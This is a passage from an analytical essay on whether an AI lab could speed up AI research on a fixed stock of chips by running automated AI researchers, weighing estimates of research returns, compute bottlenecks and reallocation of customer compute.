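| Same as in Epoch AI's estimate | 1.3 million | 7.9 million |
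| 100 times as much | 13,000 | 79,000 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,300 | 7,900 |

If expert-level systems take little compute to run, the lab can start a surge without taking any chips from customers. It would have over a million AI researchers, and coordinating them would probably be a bigger problem than running them. If each one needs 1,000 times as much compute, the lab starts with 1,300, which may be fewer than its human staff. A surge might then depend on taking chips from customers. Moving compute therefore matters most for the first generation of AI researchers, when each one takes a lot of compute to run.

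### What the lab gains by moving chips

The table shows the share of the fleet that each option gives to each use, with the change from today in brackets. Final training runs stay at 5% in every option.

| Move | AI researchers | Experiments | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| Half of customer compute to AI researchers | 30% (6 times) | 40% | 25% |
| Half of customer compute to experiments | 5% | 65% (1.6 times) | 25% |
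| Half of customer compute, split equally | 17.5% (3.5 times) | 52.5% (1.3 times) | 25% |
| A quarter of experiment compute to AI researchers | 15% (3 times) | 30% (0.75 times) | 50% |

Moving half of the customer compute shifts 0.5 GW, or about 450,000 H100-equivalents. The gain for AI researchers is sixfold only because they start with so little compute. Experiments already have eight times as many chips as AI researchers do, so the same addition would increase their compute by a smaller proportion.

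Chips are not necessarily more useful running AI researchers than serving products or training models. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab divides its research budget as efficiently as possible, each input's share of spending equals its proportional effect on research effort. For example, adding 1% more of an input that takes 10% of the budget raises research effort by about 0.1%.

Leaving out salaries and final training runs, the illustrative lab uses a ninth of its research compute to run AI researchers and the rest for experiments. Adding 1% to the AI researchers' compute would raise research effort by about 0.11%, and adding 1% to experiment compute would raise it by about 0.89%. But the second addition takes eight times as many chips, so each chip adds about the same research effort in either use. The sixfold and 1.6-fold gains don't show which move is better.

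This equality holds only if the lab had already divided its chips well and moves only a few of them. If a new model suddenly became a much better researcher, the old division would give AI researchers too little, and the first chips moved to them would be worth more than chips moved to experiments. The benefit would shrink as more AI researchers competed for the same experiments.

The lab can also free compute by serving the same customers more efficiently. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote much of the low-level code that runs the company's models, which, together with related improvements, cut the cost of serving them by 20%. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on a smaller model that drafts its text, which made generating tokens over 15% more efficient.

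If the illustrative lab could serve its customers equally well with 20% fewer chips, it would free 0.2 GW, enough to triple the compute for its AI researchers. AI systems already do this kind of optimisation well, so an internal surge could supply some of the extra compute it needs. However, OpenAI says that demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity, and that it intends to pass the savings from such optimisation on to users. A lab in that position gives up sales whenever it keeps freed chips for research.

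Serving smaller models would free more compute. OpenAI charges half as much for GPT-5.6 Terra as for Sol, and Terra scores 55 on a broad index of AI ability, compared with 58.9 for Sol. If price is a fair guide to compute, a lab that moved all its customers from a model like Sol to one like Terra would free half the compute it uses to serve them. The illustrative lab could get its 0.5 GW this way without cutting anyone off, though some customers would leave for a competitor's better model.

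### What limits a move

Chips that serve customers are easier to give to AI researchers than to experiments. An AI researcher is a trained model generating tokens, and these chips already run trained models. The lab could switch the same servers from customer requests to internal tasks, probably within days.

Some of the chips may be of little use for anything except serving models. OpenAI routes requests partly by the type of chip available, so its fleet is mixed. The software company Arcade.dev reports that OpenAI planned to serve GPT-5.6 Sol to selected customers on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second. A lab that had set up such hardware only for serving would have to adapt its training software before running training experiments on it. AI researchers could benefit from the hardware, because faster generation lets each one finish its reasoning sooner.

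Chips spread across many sites to serve customers are also hard to use for large training runs. A copy of a model can run on a small group of chips that rarely needs to communicate with other groups, but a large training run divides one calculation among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results over very fast connections. The illustrative lab might therefore be able to add fewer large experiments than the rise in experiment compute from 40% to 65% of the fleet suggests.

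Many experiments are small enough to avoid the problem, and some consist mostly of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Denain and Wu call this kind of training inference-heavy because generating the attempts takes much of the compute. A lab could generate attempts and artificial training data on chips that used to serve customers and keep its best-connected clusters for large training runs.

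The lab's contracts with customers also limit how much compute it can move. Some guarantee business customers capacity or a minimum level of availability, and breaking them could bring penalties as well as lost revenue. OpenAI says it serves 1 billion active users and more than 2 million businesses. Such a lab could slow its free service first, since those users have no such guarantees, but it might not be able to move half of its customer compute without also cutting service to paying businesses. These contract terms are mostly private, so outsiders cannot work out how much customer compute a lab could move.

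Research teams may also resist giving up chips. A reader commenting on the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025 claimed that each team at the top labs gets a compute budget in advance and queues enough experiments to keep its chips almost fully busy. If so, labs have few idle research chips to give AI researchers, and every transfer cancels or delays someone's experiment. The comment is weak evidence, and managers could change the practice it describes. OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. While budgets grow that fast, a lab can give most of its new chips to AI researchers and leave existing experiments alone.

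## Testing whether progress can speed up on a fixed stock of chips

Giving AI researchers more chips raises the pace of research once. Whether the pace then keeps rising on the same chips depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the problem with a toy lab that has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the lab's software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

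### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the general version as an equation that economists often use to study innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is its rate of improvement. E is effective research labour, which counts people and AI systems by how much research they get done. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding labour at a given moment speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling labour doubles the rate of progress. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. For simplicity, the equation leaves out any shortage of compute or data.

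Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = E^λ ÷ A^β

More labour raises the growth rate, and better software lowers it. As long as people do the research, a lab has to keep hiring to stay at the same pace. Full automation changes this because labour then depends on the software. Suppose A measures how cheaply AI systems run. When A doubles, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E doubles as well. In symbols, E = kA, where k is a constant that depends on how many chips the AI researchers have. The growth rate becomes:

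(dA/dt) ÷ A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1.

The step from A to E is less certain when better software makes AI systems more capable instead of able to run on less compute. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Nobody has established how many average researchers one brilliant researcher is worth.

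Analysts can estimate r before AI takes over the research. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so during steady progress it equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of many kinds of algorithm that found a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on large problems. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States had grown by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson trust this figure less than their others, because job and degree counts are crude measures of research effort.

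### Estimates from past research

The best data Eth and Davidson found came from image recognition, where Epoch AI estimated an r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best solution under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson considered these four fields less relevant to frontier AI.

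*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. According to Chan and colleagues, its central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The three 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals include values below 1, so the data fit either acceleration or slowdown in those subfields.

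The measure of effort is one source of this uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the different authors who had published in a field. A narrow definition of the field misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, and a broad one counts people who contributed nothing. Because r depends on growth rates, missing people distorts it only if their number grew at a different rate from the number counted.

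### Why r may be lower on a frozen fleet

All these estimates come from years when researchers were getting much more compute, which is their most serious weakness for judging a surge on existing chips. Because software and compute improved together, some of the progress attributed to researchers may have been possible only with the added compute. Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower when compute is fixed or grows slowly.

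More compute can help research progress by allowing more experiments. Some methods also work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute and fairly small gains when it uses little. As compute grew, researchers could also pick the easiest improvements at each new scale, which they could not keep doing on a fixed stock of chips.

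Image recognition gives a rough size for this effect. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months, but OpenAI, which measured the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, found 16 months. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, therefore multiplies r by 9/16 to allow for a fixed scale of hardware. The same cut would reduce Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.7–1.1. One comparison in one field is weak evidence for the size of the cut, but the estimates are so close to 1 that even a smaller cut could turn acceleration into slowdown.

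Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which AI capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, the lab needs more chips before they help again, however many AI researchers it runs. The real relationship is probably less extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues consider it established that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs more than small ones.

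They also suggest that AI researchers instructed to improve themselves on fixed chips might get around the problem by looking for methods that get more out of small runs, as university labs already do. Human researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected more compute every year and had little reason to look for others. How much the AI researchers would find is unknown.

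The illustrative lab would still reach some new scales as its scheduled compute arrives. The right value of r for this lab is probably between the historical estimates and the fully corrected ones.

### Gains that the estimates leave out

Most estimates of r count only improvements in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. They omit gains from later training and better tools, both of which have improved AI systems considerably. Eth and Davidson think that counting these gains could up to double r, and that counting new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess was therefore that r was between 1 and 4 under recent conditions, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for constant hardware.

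Forethought makes the adjustments one at a time, starting from the image recognition estimate.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Doubled | More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Multiplied by 1.45 | Gains after pre-training | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
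| Multiplied by 9/16 | No new hardware scales to exploit | 1.7 |
| Reduced by 0.5 | Researchers will have found many of the easier improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

Without the two increases, the two cuts for fixed hardware would leave r at about 0.6, and progress would slow down. The doubling has some support, since small machine learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. The other increase, 1.45, is a judgement.

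Forethought also tried counting only improvements that let AI systems run on less compute, which avoids having to value extra capability. This gave an r of 1 to 2. The estimate includes gains from techniques such as training a small model to imitate a large one, but it leaves out the reductions for fixed hardware, so it only weakly supports acceleration on a fixed stock of chips.

Forethought's simulations use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. Because so much depends on the two increases, a roughly even chance seems at least as reasonable.

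### How quickly the pace could rise

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's estimates and nothing else held progress back. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and λ−β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software has to double about 8.5 times:

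log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 8.5

Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months for the first doubling, based on the recent pace of software progress, and round up to nine doublings:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, the lab would make as much progress in about five weeks as it now makes in a year, and its software would be roughly 500 times better than at the start.

The 17-month figure depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because large groups duplicate work and cannot do every step in parallel. Growth in compute may have inflated the value. Forethought uses a much lower exponent of 0.3. It takes 0.6 as the return to parallel work and halves it because research also needs compute for experiments. The halving assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a lack of experiments. The two models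 in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) lead to opposite conclusions about whether it can.

An r above 1 does not guarantee a fast surge. If r stays at about 1.4 but the exponent on labour is 0.3, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last, so the pace of progress takes about 40 doublings and six years to rise tenfold. Forty doublings are about 12 factors of ten, roughly all the room for software growth that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill guessed was available.

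The exponent also determines how much a lab gains by moving chips from customers to research. The illustrative lab could run six times as many AI researchers by taking half of its customer compute. Once AI does all the research, this sixfold increase would make software progress 12 times as fast if the exponent is 1.40, but only 1.7 times as fast if it is 0.3.

One experiment supports the lower figure, at least for current systems. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, spent increasing amounts on AI agents working to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first but roughly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow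 task, and better agents may go further.

All these calculations also apply the growth equation far outside the conditions in which economists have tested it, which were mostly growth rates of a few percent a year. Taken literally, the equation implies infinite progress in a finite time if r stays above 1.

### The jump when AI takes over

Chan and colleagues start from today's pace of progress, whereas Forethought expects a large jump as soon as AI systems take over all the research, before any feedback takes effect. It assumes the lab can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900.

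Estimates of how much faster software would then improve are partly guesswork. Five AI researchers estimated that AI progress as a whole would be 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of about 5. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so that average implies about 10 times for software. A simple economic model gave 15. Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems may already have found the easy improvements.

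It then ran many simulations with compute held constant, using randomly drawn values for the size of the jump, r and the distance to the limits of software. In about 60% of them, the lab made more than three years of overall AI progress within one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years. These chances apply only if AI has fully automated the research and nobody pauses the work to check its safety.

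The 60% figure depends more on the size of the jump than on feedback. Three years of overall progress amount to six years of software progress, so a jump of more than six times, sustained for a year, would be enough. Forethought's range gives about a 60% chance of a jump that large, almost the same as the full simulation's result. Any doubt about the survey answers is therefore a reason to doubt the forecast about as much.

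The next table shows how many times the illustrative lab's software doubles in a year without new chips, for different values of the jump and r. The calculations use 4.5 months as today's doubling time and 0.3 as the exponent on labour.

| Jump in the pace of software progress | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 times | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| 4 times | 8 | 11 | 16 |

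Without a jump, r hardly matters in the first year. A fourfold jump gives the lab a substantial surge even if r is 0.7, because the lab gets about eight doublings, compared with fewer than three at today's pace. The value of r matters more for how long the surge lasts.

### A check against today's systems

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Their test does not require full automation. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1:

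return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. It resembles r, except that effort here includes chips for experiments as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have staff and chips.

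The response of research effort to AI capability is how much more research a lab gets done when its AI systems improve. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence of the size of this response, so they work out how large it would have to be. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score.

The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is how many points AI systems gain when training becomes more efficient. The evidence for this is better, because analysts can compare the scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency adds the same, though this could be wrong if better algorithms mainly help large training runs.

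Together, these estimates mean that progress continues at the same pace if each extra point raises research effort by about 15%. A lab would turn that extra effort into about 15% more efficiency, which adds roughly one more point. If each point raises effort by more than 15%, progress speeds up. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition for sustaining the pace if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

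The actual figure appears to be lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point.

Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2–4% per point. A gain for staff also raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because much of that effort is compute. If labour accounts for a third of the effort, as one estimate of spending on model development suggests, a fourfold gain for staff raises the total about 1.6 times, or 3% per point.

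However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If Claude had made staff only 10% more productive over the first eight points, the rest of the fourfold gain would have come over the last eight, at about 17% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows the threshold recalculated for other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, assuming research effort triples each year.

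| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training of small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training of frontier models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | Pre-training, the estimate used for the 15% | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times | All methods, including those used after pre-training | 2.1 | 7% |

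Even 9% would be enough for acceleration in the last row, where the threshold is 7%. But the tenfold estimate is from 2026, when research effort may have been growing faster than threefold, in which case the threshold would be higher. Because a lab with a fixed fleet could not keep moving to larger training runs, it might be closer to the first row, where 9% would be far too low.

These calculations leave out the extra chips a lab could buy with higher revenue. They also treat algorithmic efficiency as a single quantity, although AI is likely to improve some parts of model training much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. Suppose AI researchers can improve only the steps that use half of the compute in training. Even if they cut the compute for those steps to zero, training would become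 only twice as efficient.

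## Testing whether experiments would run short of chips

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a lab's AI workforce grew a thousandfold and its supply of chips did not, most of that workforce could end up waiting to run experiments.

The illustrative lab has 0.8 GW for experiments, or about 720,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming it employs 2,000 human researchers, each has about 360 of those chips. The 1.3 million AI researchers it might run on 5% of its fleet would have about half a chip each.

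The queue matters less if extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Researchers with more time can drop weak ideas before testing them, design smaller tests and stop failing runs early. The dispute is about how many experiments a lab can replace this way before it needs more chips.

### A formula with a ceiling

Both sides of the debate have used a standard formula from economics, which combines two inputs into one output:

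R = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the pace of research, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, which includes AI researchers. All three equal 1 at the start. At that point, adding 1% more compute raises R by α percent, where α (alpha) is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), instead.

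If ρ is above 0, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is below 0, compute puts a ceiling on the pace of research. To find the ceiling, hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. L^ρ then shrinks towards zero because ρ is negative, and only the compute term remains:

R → α^(1/ρ)

With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), so research could never go more than about 5.7 times as fast as at the start, however many AI researchers the lab ran. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which has no ceiling, although doubling labour still less than doubles the pace.

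The table shows the pace of research for different amounts of labour, with compute fixed and α at 0.5.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

If each AI researcher matched an average human one, the illustrative lab's labour would rise about 650-fold. Its research would go 4.7 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 9.5 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. So a fairly serious shortage of experiments would still allow a surge, though at ρ = −1 the speed of research would little more than double.

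The ceiling is also sensitive to α, which gets less attention. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up 59–75% of labs' research spending, and they use two-thirds as their central figure. Setting α to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2.

The ceiling rises in proportion to the number of chips used for experiments. Once scheduled compute has doubled the illustrative lab's fleet, the ceiling rises from 5.7 to about 11. Moving half of the lab's customer compute to experiments would give them 1.6 times as much compute and raise the ceiling to about 18. If ρ is well below 0, a lab with abundant AI researchers should therefore give nearly all its spare chips to experiments.

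The formula leaves out other things that could run short. Cunningham and colleagues add data, chips for training and chips for running the AIs that do the research. Even recent theory does not yet cover all of these. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour, but leaves for later work how a lab should divide its compute among its research uses.

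### Epoch AI's case for a low ceiling

Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argue that ρ is probably below 0. Their first evidence is that, among the kinds of software they have studied, AI has had the fastest growth in both compute for experiments and efficiency, each recently growing three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter but, as they acknowledge, does not show how well labour could replace them.

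The economists Oberfield and Raval estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7 in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Erdil and Barnett use this estimate and say an elasticity that low would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, though. AI researchers often test ideas on tiny models, but a washing machine factory cannot learn much by making tiny washing machines. The ratio of labour to capital also usually varies only about twofold in studies of this kind, according to Davidson's reply for Forethought. An internal surge might change the ratio several hundredfold, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

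Erdil and Barnett also point out that better programming tools, and more recently AI coding assistants, have already automated large parts of research without causing an explosion. This fits their view that experiments are the bottleneck, but it would also happen if the bottleneck were the remaining human work. Automating that work too would remove the human bottleneck but not the experimental one, and the past record doesn't show which has held research back.

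The growth of compute is a problem for the simple version of their argument. At 3.5 times a year, experiment compute grows about 280,000-fold in a decade. Suppose research labour grew a hundredfold over that decade, and the two inputs mattered equally at the start. With ρ at −0.4, labour would by now be the scarce input, and compute's share of an efficient research budget would have fallen from 50% to about 4%. With ρ at −0.2, it would have fallen to about 17%. But labs spend more on research compute than on researchers, and they keep asking for more compute.

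This is good evidence against a low ρ if K counts chips, but much weaker evidence if K counts experiments large enough to be informative about a lab's best models. The largest training runs have grown enormously too, so the number of large experiments a lab can run may not have risen at all. If so, labs have had to buy more compute every year just to keep up with the size of their models.

### What labs' own spending suggests

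Whitfill and Wu tried both ways of counting. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and used changes in prices to estimate σ. If a lab can easily replace researchers with chips, it will buy many more chips per researcher when chips get cheaper relative to pay. If it needs them in fixed proportions, the ratio will barely move:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

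H is the number of human researchers, w is their pay and p is the price of compute.

When K was all research compute, the estimate of σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean that labour and compute replace each other easily and that there is no ceiling. When K was the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, the estimate was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The formula does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

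The results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became far cheaper, and labs bought much more of it per employee, as they would if it could substitute for people. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment of similar size rose faster than wages. Labs kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

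Neither estimate is solid, and the data on research compute are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the same year's spending, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final training runs. The gap may come from different definitions of training, but it shows how little outsiders know about the ratio.

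A constant ratio is a particular problem for the estimate based on large experiments, because the number of such experiments then never changes in the data and the estimate has to rely on changes in headcount and prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot.

They also give a reason to doubt the other estimate. If total compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and it did. However, they calculated research compute as a fixed fraction of training compute, so a change was almost inevitable.

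The estimate based on total compute also varies, dropping to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. The 0.89 estimate implies a ceiling because it is below 1, but with α at 0.5 that ceiling is more than 300 times the starting pace, too high to constrain the first year or two of a surge. The estimate based on large experiments stays near or below zero in every check. Which estimate applies therefore matters far more than the exact value of either.

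### Why better algorithms may not shorten the queue

Davidson, writing for Forethought, replies that AI researchers would reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the lab can train twice as many test models on the same chips. Davidson says this undermines the original objection, which assumed that one essential input stayed fixed.

It does not work if experiments have to keep pace with the largest models. Suppose a lab has enough experiment compute for ten training runs as large as its biggest one. Its AI researchers then double the efficiency of training. The lab trains its next flagship model with the better algorithms on the same number of chips, so that model is, in effect, twice as large as the last. An experiment of matching size has to be twice as large as well. The lab can still run only ten. Whitfill and Wu write the number of experiments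 as

E = x × K/T

where T is the compute in the largest training run and x measures how far the lab can shrink an experiment and still trust the result. Better algorithms raise the useful work done by K and T equally, so they cancel out.

A lab could avoid this compute shortage by spending the first months of a surge reducing the compute needed to train and run models of today's ability, without training more capable ones. Each doubling of efficiency would then double both the AI workforce and the number of experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles R whatever the value of ρ, so the ceiling would rise as fast as the workforce. Progress would then accelerate if r were above 1, as in the growth model without a compute shortage. The lab would get a larger workforce of the same ability, which it could later use to develop a more capable successor.

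That plan requires the same improvements to help with both running models and testing ideas, but some would not. For example, a trick that speeds up text generation gives the lab more AI researchers but does little for an experiment that consists of training. Epoch AI warned in its earlier post on software returns that software progress in other areas might not much reduce the compute that experiments need.

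One can measure the overlap with a number, a, defined so that when software efficiency doubles, the number of useful experiments rises by a factor of 2^a. If a is 1, experiments benefit as much as AI researchers do. If a is 0, they do not benefit at all. Putting this into the growth equation, with ρ at 0 and compute making up a share ε (epsilon) of research effort, progress accelerates if

r × [(1−ε) + εa] > 1

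Ho and Whitfill consider the case where a is 0 and ε is about two-thirds. This cuts r to a third of its value, so all their estimates fall below 1. If ρ is below 0, the slower-growing input eventually limits the growth rate, and the condition becomes r × a > 1. The table applies both conditions to Ho and Whitfill's range of r, with ε at two-thirds.

| r before any compute shortage | Smallest a for acceleration, if ρ = 0 | Smallest a for lasting acceleration, if ρ is below 0 |
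|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 1.4 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 1.9 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

Self-sustaining acceleration on fixed chips therefore requires most of the efficiency gains to carry over to experiments, unless r is near the top of its range. Ho and Whitfill's alternative calculation, based on OpenAI's growth in staff, compute and efficiency, gives an r of about 0.96, so even a full carry-over would not be enough. A lab that couldn't sustain acceleration could still have the one-off jump in the first table.

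Davidson objects that if AI progress depended on large experiments, it should already have slowed. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. Progress did not slow over that period on the usual measures. However, the number of researchers was rising, which could have hidden a growing shortage of chips. The usual measures may also count gains that came from larger training runs as the result of researchers' work.

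### How far thinking could replace experiments

Davidson, writing for Forethought, also argues that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He reports that economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap AI research at between 2 and 100 times its current speed. He finds a cap below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, such as optimising every part of the software, thinking of much better ideas and running smaller tests.

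This is an informed judgement about something nobody has seen, and it depends on α, which Davidson assumes is 0.5. If α is two-thirds, a cap of 30 corresponds to a ρ of −0.12, so someone who shares his intuition about top speed must believe that labour replaces compute even more easily than he says.

A better argument is that the formula counts workers but doesn't account for how clever or fast they are. Economists' estimates come from factories that hired more people of the same kind. In a surge, the AI researchers would also improve. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are not much evidence, but a lab whose staff thought a tenth as fast would surely make much slower progress, and it would be strange if the quality of researchers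 stopped mattering at the level of today's staff.

A defender of the ceiling can accept this and argue that today's labs happen to be near the point where experiments become the limit. Researchers' constant requests for more compute are some evidence for that, but one would expect the same requests if both inputs were still valuable.

Time may also help, since estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero when economists look over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms cannot make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first, but eventually invent ways of working that suit the new balance. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a lab in days or weeks. That seems optimistic where the new way of working has to be tested. If the lab decided to rely on much smaller experiments, for example, it would need to run some large ones to check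 that the small ones were giving the right answers.

In principle there is no hard limit. Davidson gives an extreme example, which he credits to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which an unlimited supply of AI systems could simulate any experiment without running it by working through the neural network's arithmetic themselves. This would not save compute, because those systems run on chips too. But it does show that a formula with a fixed ceiling must fail at some size of AI workforce, though perhaps one far larger than any lab could run.

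Davidson's most practical argument is that a lab needs only one way to make progress that uses little compute. It could get better at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones, build better tools around existing models, or have models generate data to train their successors. Chan and colleagues list similar options, including algorithmic work that requires no experiments. Better tools can get more out of an existing model, but the lab would probably still have to train new ones eventually. Generating and filtering data also takes compute.

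Davidson concludes that a shortage of compute is unlikely to stop an acceleration while AI labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution, but could well stop it later. He already allows for such a shortage in his estimate of a 10–40% chance of a software explosion. He plays down the early effect a little, since at 1,000 times the labour, lowering ρ from 0 to −0.2 cuts the speed-up from 32 times to 10. A tenfold speed-up in a lab's research would still be a surge.

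### Whether small experiments predict large runs

Much of the disagreement is about x, the factor by which a lab can shrink an experiment. If AI researchers learned to get the same information from a run one thousandth the size of the largest model instead of one hundredth, the lab could run ten times as many. A constant x does not change Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion, but an x that keeps rising could relieve the shortage.

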